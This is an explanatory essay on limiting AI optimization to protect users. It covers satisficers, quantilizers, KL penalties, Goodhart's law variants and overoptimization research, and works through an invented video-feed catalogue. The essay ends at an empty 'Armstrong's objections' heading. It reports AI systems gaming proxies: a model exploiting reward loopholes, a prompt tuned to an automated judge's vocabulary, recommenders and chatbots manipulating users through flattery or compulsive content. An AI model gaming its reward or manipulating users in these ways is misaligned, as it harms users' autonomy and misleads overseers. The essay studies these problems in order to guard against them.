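# Limiting Optimization to Protect User Autonomy: Satisficing, Quantilizers and Injected Diversity

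## What does limiting optimization mean, and how could it protect a user?

Limited optimization, also called mild optimization, is an approach to AI safety in which designers deliberately keep a system from pursuing its objective as hard as it could. Many AI systems choose what to do by a score. A video app ranks clips by how long it predicts a person will watch, and a company trains a chatbot to give answers that people rate highly. These scores only roughly track what is good for the user, and a system that searches hard enough for a high score may get it by exploiting the user's weaknesses. Limited optimization keeps the same score but limits how hard the system searches. Much of the theory concerns hypothetical, very capable agents, but the same reasoning applies to the feeds and chatbots people already use.

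### A feed ranked by watch time

A simple short-video feed plays one clip after another until the person leaves. It predicts how many seconds the person would watch each available clip and plays the clips with the highest predictions. Real feeds work much like this. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, 2026) calls watch time the primary engagement signal in short-video feeds and notes that predicted watch time directly affects ranking.

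Watch time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers or users really want. They want *true value*, which is how good an outcome is for the user by the user's own considered standard. The system does not measure this directly. A person may watch a clip for a long time out of enjoyment or passivity, and the log looks the same either way, as Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mend the Measurement Gap*. A short watch is also ambiguous, since the person may have disliked the clip, got what they needed from it quickly, or skipped ahead in search of something else. Clip length also affects the measurement, since counting seconds tends to favour long videos and counting the share of the video watched tends to favour short ones.

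*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a system selects its choices for a high proxy score. A rough proxy does little damage when this pressure is low. A feed that picks at random from ten thousand clips applies none, while a feed that scores all ten thousand and plays the top one applies a lot. Retraining the feed every night on whatever kept people watching adds more. Enough pressure can lead to *proxy exploitation*, where the system raises the proxy score in ways that do not raise true value, or that lower it. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. It is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

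*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a small case from a production system in which an automated judge graded another system's explanations. A revised prompt that used the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the graded system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

A program did the scoring in that case. When the score comes from a person's clicks, viewing or approval, the optimization puts pressure on that person.

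### Autonomy and manipulation

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on preferences they would endorse on reflection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for policymakers, divides it into authenticity (having values and motives that are one's own, not the product of manipulation or deception) and agency (being able to act on them), both of which depend on competence. According to the report, researchers have not agreed on how to define autonomy in interactions between people and AI, which makes AI's effects on it hard to measure.

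*Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) proposes a way to measure how well a recommender respects its users' autonomy. According to the paper, nearly all philosophical theories of autonomy require liberty, meaning independence from controlling influences, and agency, meaning the capacity for intentional action. Recommenders weaken liberty by steering what people see. They often weaken agency too, because users seldom give informed consent and typically face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Varshney bases the measure on self-determination theory, a branch of psychology that treats autonomy as the foremost of three basic needs, alongside competence and relatedness. Psychologists in that tradition have a questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning, which covers self-congruence (roughly, whether people's actions fit their values), interest-taking in one's own experience,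 and resistance to control by others. The average of many users' answers would be the system's grade.

This is a position paper, and it includes no such measurement of any feed. The index measures a fairly stable trait, so a month of different recommendations might not change the score even if the recommendations mattered. Varshney also suggests that designers could then use this definition to help train recommenders, which would make the questionnaire score one more proxy being optimized.

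Manipulation is changing a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by means that bypass or undermine their own judgement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the existing definitions by four criteria:

- Incentive: influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Carroll and colleagues mean nothing here about machine minds or moral status. They want to separate a systematic pattern from an accident.
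- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and does not accept it has been coerced.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

One example is a recommender that nudges people into a long video series, where the sunk-cost fallacy (the urge to carry on because one has already put in the time) keeps them watching. The incentive is clear, since watch time goes up. The viewer probably doesn't know why the series appeared, and loses hours to something they had no real interest in. Intent is much harder to establish, because outsiders would have to show that the system reliably acts on the incentive, and they can rarely inspect a commercial recommender. Harm is also contentious outside easy cases, because somebody has to decide which changes in a person are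 bad, and some systems, such as a program that orders maths exercises, are meant to change what people believe.

More recent work from Google DeepMind focuses on how the influence works. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, so in their view it always does *process harm*, even when it fails or leaves the person no worse off. *Outcome harm* is the further harm done when the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that leaves them worse off. A safeguard can reduce one kind of harm without reducing the other, so a feed might show people excellent lectures but still trick them into watching.

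A system that optimizes watch time may end up manipulating people because that can be easier than finding clips they value. Such clips have to exist, and the system has to predict each person's tastes well. A hook like the sunk-cost series, however, may hold a great many people almost regardless of what is in it. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward depends on what they do. No recommender can make someone addicted with a single clip, but one that optimizes over many steps could change a person gradually.

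Chatbots can also take shortcuts, such as sounding sure, which is easier than being right. Carroll and colleagues cite the observation that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because the people who rate their answers prefer an authoritative tone. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in conversations, counts winning a user's trust through excessive catering as manipulation.

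### The hypothesis

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases limited optimization on the intuition that reward hacking takes more optimization pressure to discover than the behaviour designers want. Applied to users, the hypothesis is that manipulative strategies take more optimization to find than helpful ones, so a weaker optimizer would tend to miss the manipulative ones.

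Most safeguards need someone to notice bad behaviour and penalize it, but manipulation is usually covert. A limit on optimization could work even when nobody can detect the manipulation, which Shah and colleagues see as its main attraction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, but a picker who optimizes as hard as possible may end up with the rotten one.

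The hypothesis is compatible with the point that manipulation takes little effort, because a trick can be easy to use but hard to find, and the hypothesis concerns only how hard it is to find. But some tricks are also easy to find. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested how much the difficulty of finding a loophole matters. It trained a language model on tasks where a hint in the prompt opened a loophole to the reward, and varied how many steps it took to work out the loophole. With a direct hint, the model reached nearly the top reward within a few training steps. Hints that took one, two or three steps to work out required progressively more training, but every version eventually converged to a reward close to 1.0.

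The harder loopholes took more optimization, as the hypothesis requires, but the easiest took hardly any, and with enough training the difficulty of the others only delayed their exploitation. These loopholes were hints in a training task and didn't involve manipulating a person, so the result applies to feeds only by analogy. Wahi reaches a similar conclusion from theory. A small departure from ordinary behaviour can do harm if an exploit is close by, while a large one can be harmless if the proxy stays accurate in that direction. Whether a weak optimizer misses the manipulative options therefore depends on the setting and has to be checked for each one.

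### Four kinds of limit

A designer can build a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts an option that reaches a set *aspiration level* and does not look for the best one. A designer can instead limit how far the system departs from a *base distribution*, the ordinary and presumably safe range of actions. *Quantilizers* do this by picking at random from the top fraction of that range. A short *horizon* limits how far ahead the objective counts consequences, so a plan to reshape someone's habits over six months adds nothing to the system's score. *Injected diversity* places items in a feed that the engagement ranking alone would not have chosen. Unlike the other methods, it may leave the ranking algorithm optimizing as hard as ever, but the algorithm controls less of what the person sees.

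Closeness to a base distribution needs a measure, and the usual one is *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If the base distribution gives each output y a probability π₀(y), and the system gives it π(y), then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

with the sum running over all outputs. The result is zero when the two distributions match. It grows as the system concentrates on things the base distribution rarely produces, and it is infinite if the system does anything the base distribution never does. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A *KL penalty* subtracts some multiple of this number from the proxy score, so that unusual behaviour has to earn its place.

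*Best-of-n* is a simpler method that draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At n = 1 the system is just the base distribution, and increasing n increases the optimization pressure. Best-of-n can only return something the base distribution produced, and its KL divergence from that distribution is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues. The bound is about 1.4 nats for ten draws and about 3.6 for a hundred.

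Shah and colleagues do not expect the safety gained from satisficers and quantilizers to be worth the lost performance, because both restrict all of a system's planning, including helpful plans. They are more favorable toward combining short horizons with an overseer's approval. They noted that most of these designs had not been tested in frontier systems, with this combination as the notable exception.

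### Weak systems and better proxies

Limited optimization is different from limited capability. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a machine asked to paint one car pink. It paints one car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. A machine too weak to improve its score further would also stop there. Taylor and colleagues (2016) observe that many modern systems are mild optimizers only because they lack the resources to optimize harder, and that this gets harder to rely on as systems improve. A feed may be safe this year because its predictions are bad, then lose that protection with the next model. Game developers often limit optimization deliberately by cutting the search depth of a chess program that could easily beat its human opponents, because they want a good game and cannot readily write "a good game" into the objective.

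A different remedy is to build a better proxy, as Chang and colleagues did for YouTube Shorts. Their model treats viewing, likes, dislikes and survey answers as noisy signs of an underlying preference, and it separates out the behaviour that video length, session context and the user's general habits would predict. In live tests it raised the platform's primary measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. That is a real gain, but the new score then becomes a main input to the ranking formula, so the platform is still optimizing a proxy, though a better one. Chang and colleagues also state that by "value" they do not mean long-term user value.

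Improving the proxy reward and reducing optimization pressure address different problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that reducing the pressure does not fix an unreliable reward, and that a reshaped reward still fails under excessively aggressive optimization.

### A catalogue with invented numbers

The following example uses made-up numbers to compare the limits. Suppose a feed draws on a catalogue with three kinds of item and can show each kind any number of times.

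| Kind of item | Share of catalogue | Proxy score | True value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 60% | 0.6 | +1 |
| Filler | 39% | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Compulsive | 1% | 1.0 | −5 |

The proxy works fairly well for most of this catalogue, correctly ranking useful items above filler. It goes wrong only on the one item in a hundred that people cannot stop watching and wish they had never opened.

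A feed that chooses at random applies no optimization pressure. Its true value per item is 0.60 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.2 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0.628, and its average proxy score is 0.487. A feed that maximizes the proxy shows only compulsive items. Its score on the proxy, which is the measure on the company's dashboard, is a perfect 1.0, about twice the random feed's, but its true value is −5 per item.

The best feed for the user would show only useful items, worth +1 each. With random choice as the base distribution, that feed has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.5 nats. The proxy maximizer has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. In this catalogue, the harmful policy is therefore much further from ordinary behaviour than the helpful one, as the hypothesis requires. But the harmful policy has the higher proxy score, 1.0 against 0.6, so the limit has to keep the system at the helpful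 policy.

The example makes limited optimization look safer than it might be elsewhere, because compulsive items are rare in it. If they made up a fifth of the catalogue, with the other two kinds scaled down in proportion, a randomly chosen item would be worth about −0.45 on average, and a system that stayed close to ordinary behaviour would harm its users without optimizing at all. The table also omits process harm. The −5 measures how badly things turn out for the user, and a feed could score well on that measure while still getting around people's judgement.

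## When does pushing harder on a proxy make the real outcome worse?

The feed in the invented catalogue got worse for its user as its score improved. But some proxies stay useful however hard a system optimizes them, and limiting the optimization of those only leaves the user worse off. Optimizing others helps up to a point and then does harm, so it matters where that point lies and whether anyone can find it.

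### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these collapses by cause.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy is the true value plus a random error, the clip with the highest predicted watch time probably has both a high true value and a large positive error, so its true value will tend to be lower than its score. This happens with any inexact measure, but the problem is mild. With normally distributed noise, the top-scoring clip still has the highest expected value, so optimizing less hard gives up value.

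In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The designers may have learned too simple a relationship from ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change in the extreme range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. Watch time in the invented catalogue fails the same way. Limits on optimization work best against this variant because, according to *Embedded Agency*, typical outputs avoid it.

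Causal Goodhart happens when the optimizer's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the real outcome. A teacher who alters grades raises scores without improving learning. Similarly, a feed that starts the next clip automatically may raise watch time without serving users better. Reducing optimization pressure helps only partly. Extreme interventions can work less well than moderate ones, but a system that can set the metric directly breaks the link even under light pressure.

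In adversarial Goodhart, people with different goals exploit the proxy. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started farming them. Similarly, clip makers on a video platform might learn that they earn more when people watch for longer, and hold back what viewers are waiting for until the last second. Limiting how hard the feed's ranking optimizes for watch time reduces what they earn from this trick, but it doesn't limit how hard they optimize.

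### A measured rise and fall

Researchers had often seen language models over-optimize a proxy, but had seldom measured it carefully because human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing human judges with a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Companies use such models to train chatbots. Gao and colleagues called their 6-billion-parameter model the gold reward model and treated its score as the true value.

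The gold model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning (repeatedly adjusting the model toward answers that score well), and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

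The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score was still climbing. Simple curves fitted the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R is the gain in gold score over that model, then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines the early gain and β the later damage. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

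The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. A system that stops at half the peak distance gets three quarters of the maximum gain with a quarter of the KL divergence needed to reach the peak. Stopping early therefore gives up fairly little in this setting, and designers could leave a wide safety margin if they knew roughly where the peak was.

Improving the proxy moved the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the size of the optimized language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters left the peak at almost the same KL divergence.

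The choice of method mattered more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce both the improvement and the damage. A cap of, for example, 5 nats therefore limits the two methods by different amounts, so KL divergence can't be used to compare optimization pressure across methods. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients, α and β, using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Regressional Goodhart would show up in α. With well-behaved noise, this effect could make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but could not make it fall. They attribute the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate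 a proxy, and they warned that the curves might break once models could.

These were GPT-3 models, now several generations old, but the curve has also appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and its error was half that of a quadratic fit.

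The gold model is a weak stand-in for user autonomy. It predicts approval, so an answer that wins approval by flattery counts as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because their set-up leaves out any gap between what the labels reward and what people intend. A curve for what the user would consider good on reflection could peak earlier than theirs, or somewhere else.

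### Why the tails matter

The experiment shows a peak in one setting. To see when a peak should exist at all, write

proxy = true value + error

and suppose that a system picks at random among options whose proxy score exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold raises the pressure. An option can clear a very high threshold because its true value is very high or because its error is, and whichever of the two produces extreme values more readily will account for most of the winners.

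The relevant property is how quickly extreme values become rare in the *tail* of each distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions have light tails, and power laws have heavy ones.

For example, suppose true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first case, the error has the same distribution and is independent of true value. In the second, the error follows a power law and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. The average true value of the selected options is roughly as follows.

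| Proxy score above | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

If the error is normally distributed, half of every gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in true value, because true value and error have equal variances. This holds however strong the selection is. If the error follows a power law, modest selection increases true value, but strong selection reverses that gain. An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand draws, while a true value above 5 occurs about three times in ten million. An option that scores above 100 therefore almost certainly has an ordinary true value and a very large error.

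Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version for a model that accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to what it would have been with no selection. If the error is light-tailed and true value has no upper bound, the average grows without limit as the threshold rises. They note that this model could describe a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. The safety of such a satisficer therefore depends on its aspiration level, and with heavy-tailed error a very high level produces about the same average true value as no selection.

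Heavy tails are also a problem for limits on KL divergence. To raise its average score by c, a system can shift about c/t of its probability onto outcomes that score above t. When the scores have a heavy tail, the KL divergence from this shift shrinks to zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues conclude that some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the base distribution, yet produce no better real outcomes than it does. A small KL divergence from ordinary behaviour therefore need not rule out rare and extreme exploits.

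How selective a system can safely be also depends on the tail of the proxy's error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the correlation between the proxy and true value across all options to estimate how selective a system can be before the proxy stops being informative. With heavy-tailed error and a correlation of 0.9, they advise against selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half. A correlation of 0.99 allows selecting the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the error is normal, their approximation for a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about one option in fifty billion. A designer who knows only that watch time correlates well with satisfaction can't tell which of these limits applies.

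### Benign, weak and strong regimes

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on this work to argue for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI. It distinguishes regimes by how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the true value, and each regime has different implications for a limit.

| Regime | Example | True value as pressure grows | Effect of a limit |
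|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Value and error both normal | Keeps rising | Gives up true value |
| Weak | Value bounded, error exponential | Levels off | Does little either way, once past the levelling-off point |
| Strong | Value bounded, error a power law | Rises, then falls | Preserves the gains, if set near the peak |
| Strong and catastrophic | Error has its heaviest tail where value is lowest | Eventually falls without bound | Prevents disaster, if it comes early enough |

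Papers define "catastrophic" differently. Kwa and colleagues use it when the real outcome merely returns to its starting level, while Maier and colleagues reserve it for unlimited harm.

The catastrophic case, which is the closest to worries about manipulation, comes from a theorem by El-Mhamdi and Hoang. They drop the assumption that error is independent of true value and give the worst options the heaviest error tails. Enough selection then makes the expected true value infinitely bad, even if the proxy is right on average at every level of true value. The catalogue of clips has no infinite tails, but the proxy's one large error likewise falls on the item that harms people most.

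El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user grows attached to whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure accurately reflected the user's real tastes but underestimated this attachment. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure gave the user a satisfaction score of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice. It does show that the algorithm with the highest score can serve the user very badly even when the measure correlates well with satisfaction overall.

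The rule that lighter error tails are safer can also fail when true value and error are dependent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example where large errors go with low true value. As the threshold rises, true value falls toward its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. However, if value and error are both normally distributed, the regime remains benign despite their dependence, as long as true value varies more than error.

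Evidence about real proxies is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models give to text. They tested one of the models on ordinary chatbot text, and its scores looked light-tailed. Results on random strings of tokens were mostly consistent with light tails, though they were ambiguous for one model. They also searched for strings with extremely high scores. Using the best string they found 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.026, so this kind of exploit was inefficient. Light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. They did not test engagement measures such as watch time.

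Maier and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can tell in advance where optimization turns harmful, because nobody can write down true value and so nobody can measure the tail of the error. They regard the strong regime as a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because a proxy leaves so much unconstrained that the error can grow in many directions. They therefore want developers to stop optimization early, with a safety margin, or to restrict the model's capacity.

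The first part of this is convincing, but the claim about the default is less so. Many unconstrained directions make large errors possible, but they don't establish how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases, which is what the theorems depend on. The remedy is also awkward because a margin has to be measured from the breaking point, and if that point is unknown, the limit may be far too loose or far too tight. Gao and colleagues could find their peak only because they had a gold score to track.

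### How much information a safe proxy needs

The tail results start from a given proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a designer would have to give a very capable system for unlimited optimization to be safe.

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true reward function, r\*, gives each possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy, r̂. The agent knows the environment and picks the policy (its plan of action) with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about, which is what "consequentialist" means in the title. Manipulating someone would therefore count against a policy only if it made the outcome worse.

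In this model, a catastrophe is performance below a threshold that lies between two values. The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best expected performance of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The *primordial value* V̄ is the best expected performance from expertly optimizing a reward function that contains no such knowledge. Their example is a superintelligent machine that remakes the world to maximize a random reward function. They assume that V̄ is much worse than V₀, so the agent is dangerous because it is competent.

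Theorem 1 gives the minimum information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay at or above a safety threshold V†:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) )

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, in bits. Any message or data set from which the designers build the proxy must be at least that many bits long. Bern(v) is a coin that comes up heads with probability v, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of performance when the agent optimizes the uninformed reward function. The KL term grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The quantity p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, which is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent aiming at that outcome would reach it.

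Marklund and colleagues explain the factor 1/p with a toy case in which all outcomes are randomly divided into L = 1/p groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of every group. Each group needs its own bits, so the proxy needs L times as many bits as it would for one group.

Whether the total is prohibitive depends on the inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for V̄ + σ̄/2, and an attainability of one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. Quantities that large would make a safe proxy hopeless only if safe outcomes are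 extraordinarily rare, and the theorem takes their rarity as an input.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one compulsive clip is bad for a user would provide no information about a nearly identical clip. Real reward models are useful because they generalize between similar outcomes, so this assumption makes the designer's task look harder than it is. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. This version uses the attainability of a whole group instead of a single outcome. They argue that the bound stays large, but only for a special case in which actions have deterministic results and the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. If a capable agent could nearly always reach some member of a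 broad safe group, p would be close to 1 and the multiplier would disappear.

### Goldilocks' Law

If a safe proxy is out of reach, the designer can still reduce the pressure. Marklund and colleagues start from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

The parameter λ is the optimization pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by exp(λ × its expected proxy reward) and rescales the results to sum to one. At λ = 0, the agent behaves like P₀ and earns the contemporary value. As λ grows, the probability concentrates on the policies in the mixture with the highest expected proxy reward.

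Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) states that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero let the agent do better than V₀. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes do better than others in the actual environment.

Near λ = 0, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true reward across the starting policies. If that covariance is positive on average, a small push on the proxy increases true value at first, even when the proxy is poor and optimizing it at full strength would be disastrous.

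The invented catalogue can show how much it helps. Treat each clip as a policy and random choice as P₀.

| Pressure λ | Share of compulsive items | Average proxy score | True value per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.78 | −1.82 |

True value peaks at an optimization pressure (λ) of about 1.2, but it improves only slightly, from 0.628 to about 0.646. A feed of only useful items would give 1. Beyond a λ of about 2.2, the user would be better off with random clips. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so the company can't see the turning point on its dashboard.

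Marklund and colleagues prove that a good combination of proxy and pressure exists, but they don't show how to find it or how much it gains. Their baseline, V₀, is also low, because it is the performance of a system that knows nothing, which they describe as useless but benign. A feed that beats random clips may still be bad, especially where the ordinary range of clips is already harmful.

To find the right λ on a real platform, someone would have to vary the pressure and measure the effect on users without relying on the proxy, for example by asking them later whether they were glad they watched. Their answers are also a proxy, and they work best as a check while the company isn't tuning λ to raise them.

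## Is "good enough" a workable stopping rule for a machine?

A designer who cannot find the right optimization pressure could set a target instead. The feed would accept the first clip with a predicted watch time of at least thirty seconds. Such a target is easier to choose and explain than a value of λ, and people follow a similar rule when they sell a house or look for a job.

### Simon's rule

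The economist Herbert Simon, who later helped found AI research, proposed this rule as an account of how people decide. Economists had assumed that a rational person knows the options, can rank every outcome and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people do or can perform these computations when a choice has any complexity. In his alternative, a person sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it.

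Simon's example is a house seller who has to answer each offer before the next one arrives. The seller starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it up or down as offers come in, until an offer meets it. In general, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the search eventually ends. If an option has several qualities, such as a job's salary and climate, each can have its own level, so the person doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth.

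The rule saves a great deal of work. Simon tried a similar rule on two chess positions where looking sixteen moves ahead would involve about 10²⁴ legal variations, and he had to examine fewer than a hundred. He named the strategy satisficing in a 1956 follow-up paper and showed how an organism with very limited abilities could survive by it.

Simon's satisficers stop early because they lack the knowledge and computing power to do better. A feed that can score ten thousand clips in an instant doesn't have those limits, so a rule that makes it stop early needs a different justification.

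### When stopping early pays

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of research and finds that how well satisficing works depends on what the decision-maker knows. When the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, satisficing typically does worse than optimizing. The main exception is when options arrive in sequence, because the optimal rule is then often a threshold. For example, someone who wants to hire the best of a series of job candidates, and cannot call any of them back, should reject the first 37% and then hire the next one who is better than all of them.

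Satisficing does much better when nobody can list the possible outcomes, or when the best option is too hard to compute. For example, some marketers assume that a customer who has bought nothing for a set number of days will not come back. Across 60 datasets, this kind of rule predicted future events better than logistic regression and random forests, a standard machine-learning method. Artinger and colleagues explain such results by the trade-off between bias and variance. A complicated model makes fewer systematic errors, but it also fits random noise in its training data. A simple rule fits less of that noise, so it can predict better when data are scarce, though this advantage disappears as the data grow.

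This is weak support for a satisficing feed. A large video platform already has plenty of data. Its problem is that watch time differs from true value, and more viewing data will not fix that. Researchers could also check the marketers' predictions against whether customers came back, whereas a feed that stops at thirty seconds of predicted watch time has only met a target for a proxy of value.

### Whose reason is it?

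Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever reasonable to turn down a better option for one that is merely good enough. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker argues that the two sides are partly arguing about different things, because people can knowingly take less than the best in two ways. A satisficer in Tucker's strict sense aims at "enough" purely for its own sake. A *motivated submaximizer* aims to get as much of some good as possible but accepts less because something else, such as another person's rights, counts against the better option. Tucker finds that nearly all published defences of satisficing actually defend motivated submaximization, and that there is not yet a good argument for or against the strict kind.

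Limiting a feed for the user's sake is motivated submaximization. The designers would take more watch time if users lost nothing by it, but they give some up because they distrust watch time as a proxy when scores are high. They therefore don't need to defend refusing something better for no reason. If high scores come from exploiting people, the designers aren't giving up any true value either.

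However, the machine has only a score and a threshold, and neither includes the designers' reason for stopping there. It will therefore treat every way of reaching the threshold as equally acceptable, including ways that defeat the designers' purpose.

### The order of search

The invented catalogue shows how much this matters. Useful items score 0.6 on the proxy, filler scores 0.3 and compulsive items score 1.0. Suppose the feed accepts the first item it finds that scores at least 0.5. If it searches in random order, it rejects filler and accepts the other two kinds in proportion to how common they are. The average true value is then

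(0.60 × 1 + 0.01 × (−5)) / 0.61 ≈ 0.902

which is far better than random choice, at 0.628. It also beats the best result from gradually raising the pressure on the proxy, which was about 0.646. The threshold does better because it removes the filler without favouring a score of 1.0 over a score of 0.6.

The same threshold can give very different results when the order of search changes.

| Threshold | Order of search | Items shown | True value per item |
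|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Random | Everything | 0.628 |
| 0.5 | Random | 98.4% useful, 1.6% compulsive | 0.902 |
| 0.5 | Lowest score first | Useful only | 1 |
| 0.5 | Highest score first | Compulsive only | −5 |
| 0.7 | Random | Compulsive only | −5 |

A feed that searches its catalogue from the highest score down accepts the first item it checks, a compulsive one. It fits the definition of a satisficer but chooses the same item a maximizer would. This mistake is easy to make because ranking systems already put the highest score first, so adding a "good enough" check at the end changes nothing. Simon admitted he had no theory of the order in which people examine options, except where circumstances determine it, as they do for the house seller, but a machine's designer has to choose the order.

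Simon's adjustable aspiration level could also cause trouble here. At a threshold of 0.5, about six items in ten pass, so the level should rise. Once the level rises above 0.6, only compulsive items qualify, and they are rare. A feed that searched at random and lowered its level after ten failures would find one in only about 10% of its searches, but a feed that kept searching until it succeeded would always find one. The rule that keeps a house seller from accepting too little would therefore lead this feed to the worst items in the catalogue, unless the designer fixed the level or capped the search.

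### Armstrong's objections

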